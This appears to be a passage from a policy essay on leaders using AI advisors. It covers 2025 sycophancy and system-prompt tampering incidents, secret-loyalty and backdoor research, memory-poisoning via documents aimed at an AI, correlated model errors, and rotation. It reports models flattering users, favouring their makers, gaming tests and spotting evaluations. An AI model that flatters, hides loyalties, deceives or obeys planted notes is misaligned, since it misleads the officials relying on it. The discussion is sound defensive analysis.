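$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{19}\times\frac{0.05}{0.30}\approx 500 \text{ to } 1$$

An office could run 20 such questions in an afternoon, but nobody can check the answers to a leader's most important questions, such as whether to go to war, that quickly. She relied on the old advisor's judgement on those questions partly because it had proved itself elsewhere, and she has less basis for that inference with a model she has known for a day. Her trust should therefore carry over only in part, and least for these important decisions, even though she would especially like to rely on the new model for them.

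### Changes that users noticed in 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

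OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints of excessive flattery. OpenAI had also been monitoring early use, and by Sunday, April 27, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flawed model for about five days and went through at least three changes they didn't choose, counting the emergency change to the system prompt.

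At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. The new instructions directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed because Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. According to VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, but didn't identify who was responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change by the evening of May 15. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar episode in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

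xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. In early July, the published prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described the complaints that followed. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a software update brought back some old instructions by mistake. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update was live for 16 hours. The company blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, and to be engaging.

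The published prompts didn't help outsiders find this cause. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, first suspected two lines that xAI had published. He later noticed that the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from the published history. He suggested that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model's weights. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Willison quotes another developer who objects that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If that is right, a leader's office can't judge a new instruction just by reading it, and someone has to test it on the model that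 will receive it.

Grok 4 came out on July 9. When users asked for its opinion on some controversial subjects, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Users noticed within a day or so because they could see the searches, and xAI announced a fix on July 15.

| Change | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | Users and OpenAI | About five days |
| Grok raised South Africa unprompted | Users | Less than two days |
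| Old instructions returned to Grok | xAI, by the next morning | 16 hours |
| Grok 4 looked up Musk's views | Users | About six days |

These short durations are weak evidence that such changes are usually caught quickly. People caught these ones because they were glaring and because very many people were using the same product. A cabinet's private advisor might have 30 users, so if someone altered its system prompt, few people could compare notes. A subtler change to a public model could also have lasted for months without appearing in a table like this one.

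### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Leaders can also lose an advisor, or fear that it will change, because of a quarrel over its terms of use. Anthropic had agreed to looser terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

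- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
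- On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two votes to one, in a case about a different rule. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

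The appeals court's reasoning also applies to a leader's personal advisor, although the case was about military and intelligence uses of AI. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the department thought its contract covered (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear was about what a provider could do in future, and any customer who can't inspect the model's weights has some version of it, whether or not the provider has ever given cause for it.

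The provider in this dispute was also open about limiting its product. A customer who reads "we will not help with mass surveillance" in a contract knows about the limit and can go elsewhere, and the limit benefits the people who might have been under surveillance. A limit that the provider didn't disclose would be much more troubling for a leader.

### Divided loyalty

An AI advisor has divided loyalty if its advice systematically favours someone else's interests, or aims of its own, and the leader hasn't been told. This doesn't include openly refusing to help a minister break the law, or giving advice that serves her office against her personal interests, such as a recommendation to publish an embarrassing report. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that loyalty depends on roles. A model has to identify whose interests it represents and who may see which information, so nobody can judge its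 loyalty from a single answer without knowing whom it was supposed to serve.

An AI advisor's divided loyalty can come from the provider's interests, deliberate training, planted memories, or aims the model picked up by accident in training. These would look much the same to a leader, but the remedies differ.

#### The provider's interests

Ministers regulate AI companies, tax them and buy from them, and some now ask those companies' products for advice. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models are fair to their makers. It had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, in response to 25 types of request. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper adjusted the scores because some models give more favourable answers in general and some stories are worse.

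Models from four companies were easier on their own maker than on other companies. On a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 is total favouritism, xAI's models scored about 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no such effect in Google's, Meta's or Alibaba's models. In one of the most extreme cases, a DeepSeek model answered that a news story about its maker's alleged misuse of OpenAI's data was not a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and added that OpenAI was itself facing lawsuits over data.

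That answer might be correct, and a minister who read it alone couldn't tell that it was part of a pattern. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to find the pattern. They can't say whether the companies intended it, caused it by accident or had no part in it. The newest models from the four companies were the least partial, which may be real progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising tests. The study covered only bad news about AI companies, so it doesn't show that the models slant advice on taxes or flood defences.

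#### Loyalty that someone trained in

An AI model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it favour a particular actor's interests and hidden this from its users, operators and auditors. This definition comes from *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a longer paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. The beneficiary could be a foreign state, a company or one of its executives. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that secret loyalties to the heads of institutions would make it easier to use AI to stage a coup.

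A leader's main advisor would be an obvious target for tampering. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that policymakers could receive briefings biased towards an adversary's interests. They worry least about a general political bias, because ordinary tests can find it fairly easily. They are more concerned about models that behave normally until a particular signal appears, which are already feasible, and most concerned about models that would secretly serve someone else's interests in any situation. They judged that current models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon.

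*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) showed that small, openly available models can be given a hidden loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met certain conditions and in almost none of the others. Testers who could only converse with the models never found it unless they knew which politician to ask about. When they did know, direct questioning exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts.

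Those percentages are low, but testers can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 attempts will succeed. An office could therefore list the people and states that might want influence over its leader and test for loyalty to each, using comparable names as controls. This would be far from certain to work, because in some versions of the models the tests revealed the loyalty in 3% of attempts or none, and someone who installed a loyalty in earnest would presumably check first whether the usual tests revealed it.

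Screening the training data worked better. Another model picked out suspicious examples in samples of the data, though less precisely when such examples were rarer. Normally only the provider has that data, so a leader's office can't screen it itself.

There is no well-established case of anyone deliberately giving a commercial advisor a secret loyalty. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions looked like such a case, but xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for the company's view. If so, nobody planned the behaviour, and an advisor can come to favour its owner just because it can identify who the owner is.

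#### Planted memories

A false note in an AI advisor's memory can lead an honest model to act against its user's interests. Suppose a contractor sends the transport ministry a long tender document containing a passage aimed at the AI advisor, and the advisor's software saves a note that the minister "prefers this contractor for bridge work". Months later the advisor recommends the contractor, apparently in good faith, and the minister might not remember that she never expressed that preference.

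Researchers have shown that outsiders can influence AI systems through the content those systems read. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that outside content could make ChatGPT store false memories about its user. Willison describes a case from February 2025 in which a public post on X changed how Grok 3 answered anyone who used a certain made-up phrase. That attack relied on connected data rather than saved memory, so it would stop working once the post disappeared, while a saved memory stays until somebody deletes it.

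Models also tend to give notes a lot of weight, as the experiments on flattery showed. But planted memories are the easiest form of divided loyalty to remove. An official can read a few hundred notes in a morning and check when the minister said each one. Software that stores the source and date beside every note would make this much quicker.

#### Aims acquired in training

Training can also leave a model with tendencies that serve nobody, such as gaming its tests or deceiving users to complete a task. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 openly available models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to elicit such behaviour. They detected it at rates ranging from about 14% to 73%, depending on the model. Newer generations had much lower rates, though the researchers suspect this is partly because newer models recognise when they are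 being tested.

These rates show that the choice of model makes a large difference, but they don't estimate the share of a leader's briefings that would be deceptive, because the scenarios were designed to bring out the models' worst behaviour. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies should treat the models they use as possible insider threats, since these models have authorised access to secret material and could misuse it. For an advisor, this would mean giving it only the files it needs and no power to send anything out of the building.

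### The update dilemma

If a leader's office could freeze its advisor, nobody could secretly change the model's weights. But a frozen model becomes outdated. Connected documents can supply new facts, such as last month's election result, but they don't improve the model's reasoning or correct its habits. An office that had frozen GPT-4o on April 26, 2025, would have kept the flattering version that other users lost three days later. The provider will also eventually stop running a frozen version, which may upset a leader who has grown attached to it.

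An office that accepts every update gets each improvement immediately, along with each mistake. Every update also makes the record of good advice that justified the leader's trust a little less relevant.

A sensible compromise is to update late. Each of the four incidents in 2025 was over within a week, so an office that could hold back every change for two weeks would have avoided them all, because other users would have encountered the faults first. The office still needs a way to make exceptions, because delay is risky when an update repairs a serious flaw, particularly a security flaw. Waiting also doesn't help with faults that other users won't notice, such as a new model misreading one minister's notes.

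#### Notice periods and fixed versions

A provider can promise to announce changes in advance. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. But such a promise would have been of little use against the problems with Grok, because xAI hadn't authorised the change in May or intended the one on July 7, and so couldn't have announced them in advance. Notice is also a weak safeguard if the provider decides which changes are worth mentioning, as OpenAI's misjudgement showed.

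The office can fix the version of its advisor by choosing a dated release of the model and keeping it until the office decides to change. Providers commonly offer this to software developers but not usually in consumer apps, which is a good reason for a leader not to rely on a consumer app. The office should ask exactly what is fixed, because a dated model's filters and instructions can still change. If the office records which version gave each answer, it can later check whether the provider kept its promise.

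#### Tests on past questions

An office can test an update before accepting it by putting old questions to both the old and new models and comparing the answers. It should use the leader's real notes and documents, run each question several times, and not tell the officials judging the answers which model wrote each one. If the new model recommends something different on 30 of 200 questions, the officials can read those 30 closely, though some of the differences will be improvements.

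A newer model's training data may include the outcomes of past decisions. If the office asks in 2026 whether the government should have backed a certain battery factory in 2024, the model may have been trained on reports of the factory's bankruptcy. A good answer would then reflect hindsight. The office can avoid this by using recent or invented questions.

Such tests find common faults more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects one answer in 20 is virtually certain to appear in 200 questions, but a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing. The office can improve its odds by adding questions about decisions that somebody might want to influence. For example, it could ask the advisor to choose between its own maker and another AI supplier, then swap the two names and ask again. If the advisor prefers its own maker both times, the office has found a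 sign of bias.

OpenAI's experience suggests that an office should also listen to people who sense a problem they can't yet measure. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right, even though the measurements had not shown a problem.

#### Running the model in-house

A government can run a model on its own computers if the provider releases the weights or agrees to hand over a copy. The provider then can't suddenly alter or withdraw the model, even if a foreign government orders it to. Confidential conversations also stay on the government's computers.

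An organisation can test an in-house model in ways it often can't test a rented one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a little extra training on a copy of a model can reveal hidden behaviours, even if the testers don't know what triggers them. The method worked in controlled settings but still needs to be compared with others. It addresses the situation in which Lamerton and Roger's testers failed, where nobody knows what to ask about.

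A government that owns a copy of a model still inherits any loyalty or bias that was in the weights on delivery. DeepSeek's models, for example, are available for anyone to run, and they showed some favouritism towards their maker. Running a model in-house also gives the government's own technicians control over every layer. A prime minister who distrusts her interior minister more than she distrusts an American AI company might reasonably prefer to rent. If she runs the model in-house, no one should be able to change it alone, and she should know who has the access to change it.

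#### Contracts

A contract can require the provider to keep a version available for a set period, announce every change to the weights, instructions and filters, and hand over the leader's notes in a usable form when the relationship ends. The Pentagon's order allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. An office with four years of notes would want at least that long to test a replacement, but should plan for having less.

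Contracts deter changes that the customer can detect. They are much less effective against a slight shift in how a model discusses its maker, because the customer would have to notice the shift before it could sue. A contract therefore protects an office better if the office also tests the model. Contracts also don't bind a government that has power over the provider.

#### Outside assessors

Some of the necessary inspection can only happen inside the provider. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in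 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This is promising for leaders because it reaches the layer they know least about. Lamerton and Roger's results are another reason to give the assessors inside access, since screening the training data revealed what conversation with the finished model had missed. The assessors would need that data to do the same, and would have to repeat the screening for later updates.

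Both arrangements are very new, and neither is designed to protect any particular customer. An assessor at OpenAI won't see the line that a deputy added to the transport minister's system prompt or the false note about a bridge contractor, so her own office has to look for those. It should use tools from a source other than the advisor's provider, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends, because anyone who can tamper with a model may also be able to tamper with the software that checks it.

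## Advisor diversity and rotation

Advisor diversity is the extent to which a leader's advisors have independent errors and independent interests, so a leader can have several advisors but little diversity. Errors are independent if one advisor's mistake on a question makes it no more likely that the others are wrong too. An office relies on this when it checks its AI advisor with another company's software. Interests are independent if nobody gains from slanting all the advisors in the same direction.

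Advisors with independent interests don't always make independent errors, and the reverse is also true. An economist and an engineer who both work for a railway builder will make different mistakes, but they have the same reason to recommend a railway. Two rival ministries have opposing interests, but they share an error if they use the same faulty population forecast. A competitor's model is a sensible check on an AI advisor's answers about its own maker, since some models favour the company that made them. It is a poorer check on advice about AI regulation, because the two companies may well want the same rules.

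### What a shared flaw does to a majority

Suppose a minister puts yes-or-no questions to three advisors and follows the majority. Each advisor is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

or 2.8%. Now suppose that 7 of those 10 percentage points come from a flaw all three share, such as an outdated figure in their training data. On those questions the majority is always wrong. On the other 93%, each advisor errs independently with probability $q=0.03/0.93\approx0.032$, so the majority is wrong with probability

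$$0.07+0.93\left(3q^2(1-q)+q^3\right)\approx0.073$$

or about 7.3%. Five independent advisors would bring the figure down to 0.9%, but no number of advisors with the shared flaw can bring it below 7%.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| All three agree | 73% | 91% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| Share of one advisor's mistakes that a second exposes by disagreeing | 90% | 29% |

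A minister who assumes that the advisors' errors are independent will expect about one mistake in 700 unanimous answers, when the true rate is one in 13. The bottom row probably matters most in practice, because leaders use a second opinion to find out when to doubt the first and rarely count votes.

### Two chatbots from different companies

Ulf Kristersson consulted an American chatbot and a French one, so the makers' interests were at least partly independent. Nobody has published a measurement of how often those two were wrong together, but researchers have measured this for many other combinations.

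Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A leader who picks the most accurate models may therefore get advisors that tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers that would fool people as well.

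Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\rho$, was 0.39, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ advisors are worth:

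$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three models would be equivalent to 1.7, and no number of models could exceed 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using only the best model from each developer did not help, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

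Majority votes therefore did little better than the best single model, and often did worse:

| Test | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has scored the answers. A panel at least protects a leader from choosing the worst one. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), the pooled votes of different small models did substantially beat the best single model.

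#### Whether mixing providers helps

Using advisors from different providers makes their errors less similar, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 openly available models, partly by using their internal activity to infer whether they treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second way of reading the models.

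The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two advisors are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two advisors are each wrong 10% of the time, cutting the correlation between their errors ($\rho$) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong on the same question from 4.2% to 3.3%. A minister would get about the same reduction by keeping the higher correlation and finding two advisors that are each wrong 8% of the time. A weaker model is therefore not worth adding just because it is different.

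A second advisor is still useful. If both advisors are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are correlated at Kohli's average, the second would expose about 55% of the first one's mistakes by disagreeing, compared with 90% if they were independent and 29% in the example of the shared flaw. The 55% figure is a rough guide at best, since Kohli's models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were wrong about 30% of the time on the main test.

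Adding more models will not catch every mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 of 330 problems, and a few faulty answer keys would also raise this figure. Chen also found that a mixed panel beat a panel of similar models of equal quality, although combining models rarely beat the single best one.

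However, voting may not be the best way to use several answers. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer. A lawyer who read all the answers and checked them against the statutes could do much better than the vote did.

When several models advise a decision-maker, they should answer separately rather than debate. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debating teams of different models usually scored between the best and worst teams of copies of one model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that mixed teams did worse than the best same-model team in six of eight comparisons. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, skipping the debate was cheaper and slightly more accurate.

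#### Questions closer to a leader's

Most of these tests have correct answers to check against, but a leader's questions usually don't. The nearest evidence on strategy comes from a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, which Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, dilemmas such as whether a firm should automate jobs or use technology to support its workers. Across 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered around the same choice, whatever the details of the case. A chief executive who consulted three of them could easily take their agreement as a judgment about the company when it only reflected a management fashion.

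*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This number exaggerates the models' similarity, because each question's outcome shifts all their errors in the same direction. Even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. A better sign of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These are old models, but a minister who asked all three whether a reform would be ready on time might have received three optimistic answers.

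Even when leaders use AI advisors from different providers, their decisions may still be partly correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

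An office can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept "The reform will cost more than the present system" and also "The reform will cost less", they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the wrong claim and reject its opposite.

### Eight roles played by one model

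In August 2026, Sente Labs released OpenExecutive, an open-source system that gives its user one AI executive backed by eight specialist agents. Downes (2026), in *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive*, quotes a description of it as "a single coherent executive persona". According to TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*, the specialists include a chief strategy officer, a general counsel and a board communications director. An agent sends each request to the specialists that seem relevant, and the system can read company documents and remember earlier decisions. Its developers had reportedly lost their jobs in an "AI Transformation", and TechRadar considers the project a satire as well as a product.

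By default all eight specialists run on Claude models, so they mostly make the same errors. The roles can still help. A general counsel role would probably have caught the legal point that ChatGPT missed at Giesswein, if the system had sent it the question. But if the model is wrong about Slovak employment law, it is likely to be wrong in every role.

Switching models gives more varied answers than asking the same one again, but the gain may not be large. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between repeated answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the 50 most similar answers to an open-ended question came from about eight different models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much such scores mean, because between 20% and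 32% of pairs of answers with truly different ideas also exceeded the 2025 paper's similarity threshold. The reanalysis also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which is a point in favour of assigning roles.

A leader also loses information when the system combines the advice of all eight roles into one answer. If the strategy officer favours closing a factory and the general counsel objects, the leader may see only a moderately worded recommendation to close it. The code is open, so a company could modify it to run the roles on different providers' models and show their objections separately. Ministers who use the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor would also benefit from seeing where its 32 specialists disagree.

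### An aide who drafts with the same AI

Suppose a minister asks her AI advisor about bus subsidies and then reads a note that an aide drafted with the same AI. The note's independence depends on what the aide used the AI for. An aide who visited three bus depots, reached a conclusion and asked the AI to tidy the prose is still a second advisor, but one who asked the AI what to conclude is only passing on the AI's view.

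The 2025 review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that these models make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. But Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on Kaggle and found that only the wording of the code had become more similar, with no sign that contestants' approaches had. If that also holds for policy notes, a familiar AI style is poor evidence that the aide took the judgement from the AI. The minister can ask what view the aide held before consulting it.

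People who have not consulted the same AI are probably the best source of independent errors. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tests, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. Those people were strangers, however, and officials who trained at the same universities and eat lunch together are likely to be less independent.

*RareLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI teams were on average less accurate than the better partner alone. Teams tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the better partner, presumably because people overruled good advice. *RareLens* adds that combining a person with an AI helps most when the two make different mistakes.

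Medical trials also suggest that people miss much of the benefit of AI advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with AI assistance did worse than leading models alone, and transcripts showed that the doctors had left out many appropriate suggestions. If they had added every AI suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did, so the two had complementary strengths. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They then corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, and this gain outweighed the cases where they abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's. A prime minister's decisions are harder to assess than a diagnosis, so it is uncertain how well either result applies to them.

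### Multiple advocacy

Political scientists were working on this problem long before AI. Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents turn the conflicts inside their own administrations into balanced debate. The executive would have three tasks:

1. Make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options.
2. Compensate for differences in the resources the advocates have.
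3. Find and correct failures in the process before they affect the choice.

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* describes a "mixed system", in which central management creates the conditions for a structured debate among people from different parts of the organisation or from outside it. This differs from leaving departments to fight among themselves. George gave the job of managing the debate to a custodian, an official who oversees the process without advocating a policy.

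Critics doubted that a presidential assistant would have enough influence over powerful departments to act as custodian. Custodians also have opinions of their own. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, examined four episodes, including arms control talks with the Soviet Union and the fall of the Shah of Iran, and concluded that the national security advisor Zbigniew Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate. Debate can also turn hostile, and *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, describes presidents as trying to avoid both excessive conformity and destructive conflict.

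#### Appointed and real dissenters

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan whatever their own view. According to the same review, this gives some protection against conformity, despite serious practical difficulties.

Experiments suggest that people respond better to someone who really disagrees than to someone playing devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were all preprogrammed. Some participants believed the dissenter held a different view, and others knew the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their own initial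 position. A follow-up by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions, and real dissent again produced better results.

In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about this research, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that a real challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

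#### Which parts AI advisors could carry out

AI advisors suit George's first two tasks quite well. They can prepare a case for five options as easily as for one, so an option can still be considered even if no department wants it. This would reduce the power an advisor gets from offering a single option. They can also help the weaker side. If the treasury has 200 economists and the environment ministry has four, a good AI analyst is worth more to the environment ministry.

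The third task needs a person who will tell the prime minister that nobody has argued for the cheapest option, and keep telling her when she is annoyed. An AI could list missing options for the custodian, but it should not be the same model that wrote the cases.

When an AI is told to argue against a plan, the prime minister knows it is playing devil's advocate, and she might respond by thinking of better defences for the plan. The exercise can still turn up a fact she had missed, such as a deadline in the dam report, which is useful whoever raises it. Her office can get closer to real dissent by asking different models a neutral question, without revealing which plan she prefers, and showing her where they disagree. Whether leaders would treat that disagreement as real is untested.

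In a more promising arrangement, people argue the opposing sides. For example, the finance and environment ministers could each argue for what they believe, with help from AI advisors that run on different providers' models. The prime minister could then question two people who will have to live with the result.

### Rotation

Rotation means replacing the advisor at set intervals, which gives a leader diverse advisors over time instead of all at once. Unlike a memory reset, it changes the model as well as its notes. A successor can review its predecessor's advice without a bias toward defending it, but how many mistakes it finds depends on how different the two models are. In the earlier example, a successor with independent errors would find 90% of its predecessor's mistakes, while one with mostly shared errors would find only 29%.

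Company auditing is the best-known precedent for rotating advisors. Auditors check the accounts of companies that pay them, just as an AI provider depends on subscriptions from people its product should contradict. Supporters of rotation worry about how a long relationship affects an auditor's mindset, as Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey explain in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*.

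Audit rotation rules differ in whether the partner or the whole firm must change. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. One study of American partner rotation had a sample of 2,385 partner changes between 2008 and 2014 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). The European Union generally requires a new firm after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. In 2011, the American audit regulator asked for comments on mandatory firm rotation, citing the risk of "a strong bond with the client over time". CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports that the companies that responded overwhelmingly opposed it and that the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it.

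The evidence on whether long tenure harms audits is mixed. The 2018 article covers a study that measured audit quality by how long errors in company accounts lasted and found that long tenure made audits worse. The magazine CFO adds that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American accounting reform, roughly halved the harm. But *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* argues that companies with long auditor relationships differ from others from the start in ways that also affect audit quality. It found no evidence that quality changed when it followed the same company and auditor over time. Jackson, Moldrich and Roebuck (2008), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, concluded that the benefits of rotating audit firms were minimal, if any, once they considered the costs.

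Much of the harm from rotating auditors comes from lost knowledge, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works and may miss things its predecessor would have recognised. Any study of leaders would have the same selection problem as studies of auditors, because leaders who keep an AI advisor for eight years probably differ from those who drop it after one.

Rotation should be less disruptive with AI advisors than with auditors. A successor can read the office's files quickly, and the office can run both advisors side by side for a month. It can also ask the old advisor questions after the change, as long as the provider keeps it available. Knowledge that nobody wrote down is still lost. The successor should not inherit the old advisor's profile of the leader, because that profile would carry over some of the slant that rotation is meant to remove.

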